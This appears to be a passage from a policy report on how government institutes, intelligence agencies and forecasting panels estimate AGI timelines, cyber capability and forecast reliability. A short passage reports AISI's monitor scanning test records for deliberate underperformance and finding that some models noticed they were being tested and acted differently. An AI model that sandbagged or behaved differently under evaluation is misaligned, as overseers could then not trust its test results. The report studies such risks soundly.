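By May 2026 AISI had tested two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above the eight-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from them. Two models are too few to distinguish a one-off jump from a faster trend, and AISI's tasks had become too easy to measure either model properly.

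To estimate a horizon, evaluators need to see where a model starts to fail. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could therefore tell that both models' horizons were long but not how long, so any new doubling time would have been largely a guess.

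Even without a third estimate, the results show the risk of using the earlier trends as forecasts. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and within eight months Mythos Preview was completing every eight-hour task AISI had. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time and AISI had few human timings for the longest tasks. But an official who had projected forward from Sonnet 4.5's result would have expected this level of ability much later than it arrived.

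The older figures are still in use. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee about AI on 30 November 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* explained his concern by citing the eight-month doubling time and the February figure of under five months, and added that the strongest models since then were improving even faster.

### Harder tests

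AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. It had also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. An earlier version had not completed both ranges, so an official who tracks only new model names can miss an improvement.

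Those networks were small and undefended. AISI then spent five months preparing Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. On 1 December 2026 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which is only about a third of the median.

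AISI called progress since April "striking" and said there was no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow, which is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence it will continue. Zero Energy also can't show a growth rate, because counting solved runs gives the same score to a model that nearly succeeds and one that makes no progress. The change from no successes to complete success may therefore make the improvement between models look more sudden than it was.

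The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. Help Net Security noted, however, that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could all improve the results.

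### American and allied statements on pace

CAISI measures how far Chinese models are behind American ones. For its evaluation of V4 Pro, it combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, using a statistical method similar to the one used for Epoch AI's index. It found that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. Its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, also found that the model was the best in China but behind the leading American ones.

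This eight-month lag is unrelated to AISI's eight-month doubling time. Chinese models could stay eight months behind whether American progress was fast or slow. If the lag holds, a Chinese system would match the first American AGI about eight months after it appeared. Knowing this helps officials plan export controls, but it doesn't help them estimate when that first system will appear.

CAISI's results also show that a near-perfect score on AISI's cyber tasks doesn't mean a model has mastered the field. GPT-5.5 had little difficulty with AISI's longest tasks, but it solved 71% of CAISI's set of 285 difficult cyber problems. The scores are not directly comparable because the two institutes used different tasks and budgets.

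On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Canada, Australia, Britain, the United States and New Zealand warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The agencies were describing how quickly security advice goes out of date, but the headline presented this as a prediction of when attacks would begin, even though Anthropic had already reported an espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI in 2025. CBS News' headline, *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, went further.

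The joint warning is consistent with AISI's finding that cyber capabilities are advancing over months. But it may not be independent evidence, because AISI works with the NCSC, which represents Britain among the five countries' agencies.

### What the tests can say about arrival

AISI states that its cyber evidence cannot show how the pace of progress will change or when AI will reach any particular threshold. AISI also chooses many of its tests for their relevance to national security, so they are not a representative sample of cognitive work, which makes it harder to use the results to estimate when AGI will arrive.

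Officials can draw firmer conclusions from a model's successes than from its failures, because evaluators can easily miss an ability. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around a leading model, and the model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points with no change to the model.

A model might also underperform on purpose. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of this and found no model that reasoned openly about doing badly. In a few cases, however, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledges that its monitor could have missed less obvious cases.

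For an education ministry, this is a good reason to strengthen the computer networks that schools depend on, which it should do whether AGI is three years away or thirty. It is not a reason to rewrite a teacher-training plan that runs to 2035. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack in November 2026 that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

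AISI came closer to giving a date that month in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that the prospect of AI systems developing their own successors without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reported. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they thought that using AI in AI research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

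That year is when faster progress might start, not when AGI would arrive. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter's date, cautions that nobody knows how far or how fast AI research will be automated, and that progress could slow as well as speed up.

The evidence behind the letter is also less independent than AISI's test results. Inc. Russia reports that de Zoete and Burnikell drew partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. They acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments. An official who cites the letter to confirm executives' claims about automated research may therefore be relying on figures from the executives' own companies. The newest models' results on AISI's own simplified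 AI research tasks would be a better check.

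## US intelligence and defence assessments

If the 18 US intelligence agencies and offices have an independent estimate of when AGI will arrive, they have not published it.

### How the agencies reach a judgment

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates judgments that several agencies share. For a formal estimate, its analysts write a draft, the agencies argue over the wording, and any that still disagree can record a dissent. The council also prepares the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a public report that Congress requires. Gabbard (2025) told senators when presenting the report that it drew on secret collection, open sources and information from the private sector.

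US intelligence analysts use fixed words for likelihood. Under their agencies' standards, "probably" means a chance of roughly 55 to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95% or more. Analysts state their confidence separately, because even a judgment that something is likely can rest on thin evidence. Public versions sometimes omit the confidence level. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) reports the CIA's view that COVID-19 more likely came from a research-related incident than from nature. The passage doesn't mention that the CIA had low confidence in that view when it announced it two months earlier.

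Most estimates stay secret. The foreword to each threat assessment ends by offering more information "in a classified setting", which doesn't help civilian planners, such as those responsible for teacher training. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, an opinion article, defends the public edition's lack of detail by arguing that its judgments rest on large volumes of classified material. This is a fair defence, but outsiders still cannot tell whether analysts have answered a question in secret or never considered it.

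### What the threat assessments contain on AI

The latest edition, by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), uses information up to 14 March 2026. About one of its 34 pages covers AI. The agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and say it is essential that people keep control of the machines and of how AI is used. They describe China as the most capable competitor. They also say that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and they expect its effect on every industry to grow "during the coming years".

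The page does not mention AGI or give an arrival date, though two of its phrases could mislead a reader looking for one. The agencies write that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, but that is a target for China's relative position, which it could reach or miss at any level of AI capability. The phrase "shows no signs of slowing" describes global interest in AI, not progress in its capabilities.

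In her prepared statement to the Senate on 18 March, Tulsi Gabbard, then ODNI's director, described AI capabilities as "rapidly advancing" and spoke of machines that might autonomously violate the interests of the American people (ODNI, 2026). This warning about control is slightly stronger than the report's, but it also has no year or probability.

Earlier editions were no more specific about arrival.

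| Edition | How the agencies treat AI | Years or periods attached |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI is "moving into its industrial age"; it may help design chemical weapons and let governments repress critics abroad | "The next several years", for repression |
| 2025 | No section of its own; AI appears mainly as a tool of China and Russia | 2030, for China's aim to lead |
| 2026 | A section of its own, with a warning about human control | 2030, for China's aim to lead |

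The first row relies on the quotations in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which include nothing about AGI. Over the three years, AI became much more prominent in the reports, and the agencies began to treat it as affecting every other threat. This prominence is a sign of concern, but officials can't use it to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

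The Annual Threat Assessment mainly covers the coming year, but the agencies sometimes look further ahead. In the 2026 edition, they project that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will rise from over 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The one-year focus therefore doesn't prevent them from assessing when AGI might arrive, even though most forecasts put it more than a year away.

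Quantum computing is a closer comparison, since it also involves a machine that nobody has built. The agencies define the threshold that matters as a quantum computer able to break current encryption. They write that no country has one yet, call the timeframe for moving to quantum computing "unclear", and list the technical obstacles. Officials can learn from the passage what to watch for and why the experts are unsure, even though it gives no date. The agencies could easily have included a similar paragraph on AGI.

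In 2021 the National Intelligence Council published a second public product, *Global Trends 2040*, which looks much further ahead. It covers about two decades, including the date Hassabis gives. Its five scenarios concern relations between states, such as a revival of democracies or a world split into separate economic blocs. The report is close to worthless as evidence about the current claims because none of its scenarios depends on the arrival of AGI and the council wrote it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

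### The CIA's "still unclear"

In July 2025 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive. He said it could be a "true game changer, if it emerges", for both national security and spying. The newspaper defined AGI as AI that performs at least as well as people across all cognitive domains. This is stricter than the British government's definition, which uses "most" instead of "all".

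Ellis's answer is compatible with AGI arriving in 2028, in 2060 or never. It rules out only that the CIA was then confident AGI would come early, or confident it would come late, and was willing to say so. He spoke before the rapid gains of 2026, so an official who quotes him now should say which month he spoke in.

Ellis also said the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough, and that the CIA's director wanted to change this. Earlier that year, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American developers. Officials should therefore be wary of assuming that a secret estimate, if one exists, rests on much better information than the public trends.

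### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to look at the question directly. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has the full text under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

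The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and other technologies that could enable AGI, "across multiple time horizons". (Here "time horizons" means planning periods, such as five or ten years, and is unrelated to METR's measure.) The technologies include frontier models, agents, new chip designs and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. The committee must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, up to and including AGI.

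This law is the clearest official request for a view on AGI since the Pentagon commissioned JASON's study in 2016, but it has two large gaps. It doesn't define AGI, so the committee's members can choose how demanding a definition to use. It also doesn't ask the committee to make its own forecast, so a summary of METR's chart and a few company statements would arguably count as analysing a forecasted trajectory.

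The membership is also very different from JASON's. Congress reserved seats for the holders of 13 senior posts. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and the other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Outside researchers can take part only if the Secretary invites them through the department's "innovation centers". Members this senior can act on their conclusions, which JASON's scientists could not, but few will have time to study whether a training method is about to stop working.

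In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. They worry that its members will delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies the law but avoids the hard disagreements. The committee only has to meet quarterly, so it might meet three or four times before it reports.

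As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either step, so this is weak evidence of neglect. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the Pentagon's plans within 60 days.

The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027. The Deputy Secretary must submit it in unclassified form and publish it, though he may add a classified annex. Disclosure by default is unusual, and it makes the report more promising for foreign officials than anything the intelligence agencies have produced. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 but has no further report to write.

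### The Super Intelligence Force

A second American report is due at almost the same time. In early October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force with 120 days to report, which takes it to about the end of January 2027. Its subject is the risks and opportunities of AI and the role of the federal government, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

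"Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The existence of a White House task force on superintelligence therefore doesn't show that the government believes AI far more capable than people is near.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence since August 2026, leads the task force. He is a lawyer and former financial regulator, not an AI researcher. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, and the venture capitalist David Sacks among the outside participants. The group will review AI risks and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, but will leave risk management mainly to industry. It will also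 consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

These accounts of its task do not include estimating when AGI will arrive. Clayton could still ask for such an estimate, since the National Intelligence Council works for him. A report on the risks of AI over the next decade would also be hard to write without some assumption about how fast AI will advance.

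An estimate that Clayton commissioned for this purpose would have its own weakness, because intelligence analysts are supposed to inform policy without having a stake in it, and their director is also in charge of the policy review. The task force exists to keep the United States ahead, and Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high". An early date for AGI would strengthen that argument.

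### Two explanations for the silence

The public record could mean that the agencies don't expect AGI soon and saw no reason to discuss it. This reading fits the threat assessment's mainly one-year scope. It also fits the 2026 edition's description of AI, which focuses on systems that generate text, images and video and barely mentions agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

But the agencies do publish negative judgments about specific years on questions that policymakers care about. In the 2026 edition, they assess that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. They could just as easily have said that AGI was unlikely before 2030, which would have been news. Ellis also could have called AGI distant but instead said its timing was unclear.

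The other explanation is that nobody asked them. The agencies mainly study what foreign powers are doing and planning, and the law restricts what they may collect on Americans. But the companies most likely to reach AGI first are American. CAISI found that Chinese models trail by about eight months, so the most informative evidence is in California, where agencies focused on foreign intelligence have little authority to look. The 2025 edition is consistent with this explanation, since its passages on AI cover what rival states are doing with it.

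This explains the agencies' silence about OpenAI and Anthropic, but not about China. Estimating when a Chinese laboratory might build AGI is ordinary intelligence work, much like estimating when Iran could build a long-range missile, which the agencies do publicly. The agencies must also know something about American systems, because the president told them in a June 2026 memorandum to speed up their purchases of the most advanced models, as Basumallik and colleagues note.

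Secrecy could explain that gap, since the agencies may well have a judgment on Chinese progress that they can't publish without revealing their sources. Politics could also explain it. Defense One observes that the 2026 edition has almost nothing on AI and election interference, a prominent topic in 2024, after an administration hostile to work on the topic took office. The interference had not stopped. Because the report can drop a documented problem within two years, its omission of a speculative one is very poor evidence of what analysts believe.

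The record suggests that the agencies have been publicly silent on when AGI will arrive mainly because they were never asked for a public answer, with secrecy explaining the rest. Their silence gives officials little reason to adjust a forecast. As an example with invented figures, suppose an official starts with a 50% estimate that the agencies privately expect AGI by 2030. If agencies that expect this would leave it out of a public report 90% of the time, and agencies that don't would say nothing 95% of the time, the silence lowers the official's estimate only to about 49%.

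A senator could distinguish the explanations much better by asking Clayton at the next public hearing whether the agencies have a coordinated judgment on AGI before 2030. "We think it unlikely" would support the first explanation, and "we have not been asked" would confirm the second. An offer to answer in closed session would suggest that a judgment exists, but officials outside the session would still not know what it is.

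The Pentagon committee's report, if it appears on time, will give another indication of whether the US government has its own assessment of the path to AGI. If the report cites an intelligence estimate, someone must have requested one. If it relies instead on METR's trend, published surveys and what the companies told the committee, the US government probably has little information that a foreign ministry couldn't get from public sources.

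## Forecasting panels and platforms

American intelligence agencies have not published a date for AGI, and the tests and trends from other official bodies don't give one either. Officials who want a year with a probability therefore need forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel, Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast on its public website, and British and American officials have used forecasting platforms made for government.

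### Who answers, and what they gain by being right

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and the institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts in the first waves included 119 who worked on AI policy and 68 economists, so the expert median does not represent the view of people who build AI systems.

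According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, most of the superforecasters earned that title by predicting geopolitics in a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2010 to 2015. The rest did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

Forecasting contests usually reward accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score encourages honest forecasts because someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%.

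No one can score a forecast about 2050 this way for a long time, so on some questions LEAP asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will conclude. This rewards good guesses about colleagues' views, and the answers are easy to misread. The original version of *Introducing LEAP* presented 23% as the chance of "rapid progress" by 2030, but experts had estimated what share of the panel would later choose that description. A panelist who was sure that progress would be slower might still expect 23% of her colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

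LEAP's results are public, and the institute intends them for policymakers. One visible tie to officials is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the institute and outside economists. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where Karger works, published it as a working paper, with a note that the views are not necessarily the bank's.

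Metaculus doesn't select its forecasters, and about 1,800 people have answered its question on when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. The question opened in January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200 unless such a system arrives sooner, so many of them may never learn their score. Forecasters on the site compete mainly for points and a place in the rankings, though some tournaments also pay. Metaculus (2025) lists RAND as a sponsor of one on policy questions, which had $10,000 in prizes.

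AI Impacts, an American research project, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. They know the technology but weren't chosen for forecasting skill. In 2023, 2,778 of them responded. AI Impacts doesn't score their answers, and it runs the surveys only occasionally, so officials can't use them to track month-by-month changes as they can with LEAP or Metaculus.

### Platforms made for governments

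Britain launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. A year later, 1,300 civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff from 41 departments and several allied countries had made forecasts on it, though only about 200 did so regularly, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Participants could use only public information. The site ranked them by accuracy, with virtual badges and branded notebooks as prizes.

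Forecasters were anonymous, so a junior data scientist could contradict an ambassador. In October 2020 their answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity in Mozambique was higher than analysts had thought, which later proved true. By 2021 the forecasts were reaching policy teams working on COVID-19 and counter-terrorism.

Georgetown University started the American platform as Foretell. The University of Maryland took it over in 2022 as INFER, and RAND acquired it in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND's *About INFER* lists the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department among the bodies the platform supported. Anyone could join, and most forecasters were unpaid and received only a ranking. RAND paid a smaller group of "Pro Forecasters", chosen for accuracy and participation, a monthly sum for ten hours' work. In 2024 there were 50 of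 them, and they consistently beat the wider crowd, according to RAND (2024).

INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar, which by then had 2,000 forecasters, would ask their separate crowds the same questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, and compare the answers. Agreement between two crowds is useful evidence, but less so here because both drew on the same public information.

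Government platforms are better suited to narrower questions than when AGI will arrive. For example, RAND's researchers asked about China's ability to make advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits on chips, and compared the crowd's answers with those of RAND's own analysts. An official planning export controls could use the results. The projects RAND described for 2024 did not include a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

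A forecasting question can be scored only if it has a deadline and an outcome that nobody can dispute afterwards, but ministers tend to ask what Russia wants or whether AI will change everything. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasters and is now the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist, calls this the "rigour-relevance trade-off". Officials also need the reasons behind a forecast, since a percentage alone gives a minister little to argue with.

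In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) attributed the struggles of American platforms partly to developers who had no clear user in mind and benefits that officials found hard to see. They praised Cosmic Bazaar as a model and had high hopes for INFER. But by August 2026 RAND had closed its platform, leaving a read-only archive of 298 scored questions. In Britain, the latest public evidence of a government platform is a notice from the Cabinet Office (2024) seeking a supplier of crowd-forecasting software. Officials who want a forecast for AGI therefore rely mostly on panels and websites that governments don't run.

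### Combining five answers

A panel's published figure depends on how the organisers combine the answers. If five people put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 27.4%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% |
| Simple average | 27% |
| Average, with the 2% forecaster counted three times | 20% |
| Average, with the 90% forecaster counted three times | 45% |

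The median limits the influence of one extreme forecast but hides strong disagreement. It would still be 10% if the highest forecast were 31% instead of 90%. One extreme forecast can skew the simple average, and here the 90% forecast alone contributes 18 of the average's 27 percentage points.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the organisers divide each probability by the probability that the event won't happen. A 90% chance becomes odds of 9, and a 10% chance becomes odds of 0.11. They multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, which is 0.215, and turn that back into a probability by dividing it by 1.215. This method gives more weight than a simple average does to a forecaster who is nearly sure that an event won't happen. Lowering one forecast from 2% to 0.02% barely changes the average but cuts that forecaster's odds about a hundredfold.

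Weighting forecasters by their record makes sense if past accuracy predicts future accuracy on the same kind of question. In the example, the result more than doubles depending on which forecaster has the better record. For AGI, the organisers would have to choose which record to use, and a forecaster who did well on elections may have done badly on AI benchmarks. Epoch AI used a more openly subjective method in a review of earlier AI forecasts, asking people how much weight they would give each one.

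LEAP's headline dates are medians. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent answers more weight, and AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's answers and averages the curves. Two groups with identical opinions could therefore produce different dates if their answers were combined by different methods.

### The dates in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI under a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform top professionals at an affordable price. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and a median year of 2050 if that happened. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

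The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (50% of 80%). The Forecasting Research Institute also published the experts' quartiles, so the same calculation works for two other years.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | About 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | About 40% |
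| 2065 | 75% | About 60% |

The experts' unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between those years.

These figures are approximate because the median answers of 80% and 2050 may come from different people. In a panel of three, for example, one member might give a 60% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. The second might give 80% and 10%, and the third 95% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 8% and 86%, so the median is 30%. The institute could remove this error by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

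The wording adds another uncertainty, because panelists were forecasting the panel's majority view. The panel is due to run for three years, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical. A majority might also recognise AGI some years after it first existed, or announce it too soon.

Experts on the same panel expect large effects from AI sooner than they expect AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would affect society at least as much as agriculture did, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The AGI figure comes from medians rather than an average, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, a finance ministry that tracked only the AGI date would miss the panel's forecast of earlier large effects.

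Metaculus's dates are much earlier, and its criteria are different. According to The Decoder, a "weakly general" system must do things a typical college graduate can do easily, such as answering the mathematics questions of a US college entrance exam from a picture, and must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. For "general AI", Longterm Wiki lists a Turing test (passing as human in conversation), robotic skill, and high scores on exam questions and programming problems. Neither list requires a system to do a person's job at a reasonable cost.

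| Date of the Metaculus forecast | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus forecasters moved their dates later during a year of fast progress, then earlier again. The July figures are doubtful, because another copy of Metaculus's question list, also dated 26 July, shows August 2028 and October 2032. Either the first forecast moved by almost a year and the second by almost two within a day, or one copy is misdated. An official who quotes Metaculus should check the live question and record the date.

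Metaculus forecasters can put probability on dates beyond the end of a question's range, so their medians don't need the kind of correction that LEAP's do. By February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had put only 1.7% beyond the range, while LEAP's experts put about 20% on no agreed AGI before 2100. The two groups therefore differ about whether their versions of AGI will arrive at all, as well as about when.

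Forecasts in AI Impacts' 2023 survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, provided science continued without major disruption. When they were asked about machines that could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people respond to the question. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in the 2022 survey. Because these estimates change so much with the wording and from one year to the next, they are a poor basis for a plan that depends on one particular decade.

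For the education ministry, with a teacher-training plan that ends in 2035, the choice of panel makes a large difference. Forecasts from LEAP's experts imply less than a 20% chance of AGI by then, while Metaculus forecasters think general AI is more likely than not. LEAP is the better starting point if its members can judge the pace of AI, because its definition is closer to the ministry's question of whether software could affordably do a professional's work.

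### How the panels have done so far

LEAP's members underestimated the pace of AI progress on several recent questions. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, as the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

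That miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

The forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success went out of date while the survey was still open. When the survey began, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters expected 3.5 hours, and the public expected 3 hours. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

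Panelists also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecasts were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Progress could slow before then, but it would have to slow markedly for the experts' median to be right.

In a September 2025 paper, the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on competition mathematics, exam questions across many subjects, and understanding long texts.

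Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In the 2025 contest that Epoch AI reviewed, they expected a higher score on real software faults than any model achieved. Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, but the question was still open in July 2026. One median that fell too early is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because half of a well-calibrated set of medians should fall too early. But the shift of almost 17 years shows how strongly one period of news can affect a long-range forecast.

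LEAP's members change their minds more slowly. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then asked them again nine months later. The experts' average rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. They may be sensibly refusing to overreact or repeating the mistake they made on the benchmarks.

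LEAP's panel underestimated how fast models would improve at tasks that a computer can mark, so an official has good reason to move its forecasts of test scores earlier. There is less reason to move its AGI date by the same proportion. The panel might still be right that AI will take decades to work reliably in every profession, because that depends on abilities these tests don't measure.

### Whether short-range skill lasts for decades

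Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly quickly. Tetlock's team in the 2010–2015 tournament beat the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market by 25 to 30%, according to Ciocca and colleagues, and its best members stayed accurate over several years. But their accuracy on events a few months away may not carry over to something 25 years away.

*Superforecasting in a nutshell*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, says nobody knows how well the method works at long range. Its author suspects that superforecasters' long-range probabilities would be well calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 20% would happen about 20% of the time, but would do little to distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could therefore give a minister almost no help in choosing between 2035 and 2060 as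 the likely arrival date for advanced AI.

Researchers would need many old forecasts about distant events to test this, and AGI is a single event. The superforecasters' earlier median of 2047 therefore does not prove that the experts' median of 2050 is too late, and both groups could be overlooking the same thing.

A partial test is available sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. If those panelists also gave much earlier dates for AGI, officials would have a modest reason to lean earlier than the overall median. The reason would be only modest because people who are most accurate on a few fast-moving benchmarks may simply always expect fast progress.

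Officials can also break the distant question into nearer ones, as Foretell did for technological competition with China. Forecasters estimate how likely a near-term sign would be if the distant event were coming and if it weren't. Suppose an education ministry starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. Its forecasters give AI a 60% chance of reliably finishing month-long projects outside software by 2029 if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 15% chance if it isn't. Seeing that sign would raise the ministry's estimate to 50%, because the chance of seeing it with AGI by 2035 (0.2 × 0.6) and the chance of seeing it without (0.8 × 0.15) are both 0.12. Not seeing it by the end of 2029 would lower the estimate to about 11%. The conditional estimates are still guesses, but the ministry could decide now what it would do at 50%, and by 2030 it could check whether its forecasters had been right about the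 sign.

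## Legislative research services and parliamentary inquiries

Most members of parliament have no forecasting panel to consult and few technical staff. When a company head tells them that AGI is three years away, they can check the claim by asking their parliament's research service for a briefing, or a committee can question people who might know.

A legislative research service works for members of every party, so its staff avoid taking sides on policy. They summarise what others have published, often to a deadline set by a debate or a bill. The Congressional Research Service does this for the US Congress, which also has the Government Accountability Office to audit federal programmes and assess technologies. The UK Parliament has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology and the House of Lords Library, and the European Parliament has the European Parliamentary Research Service.

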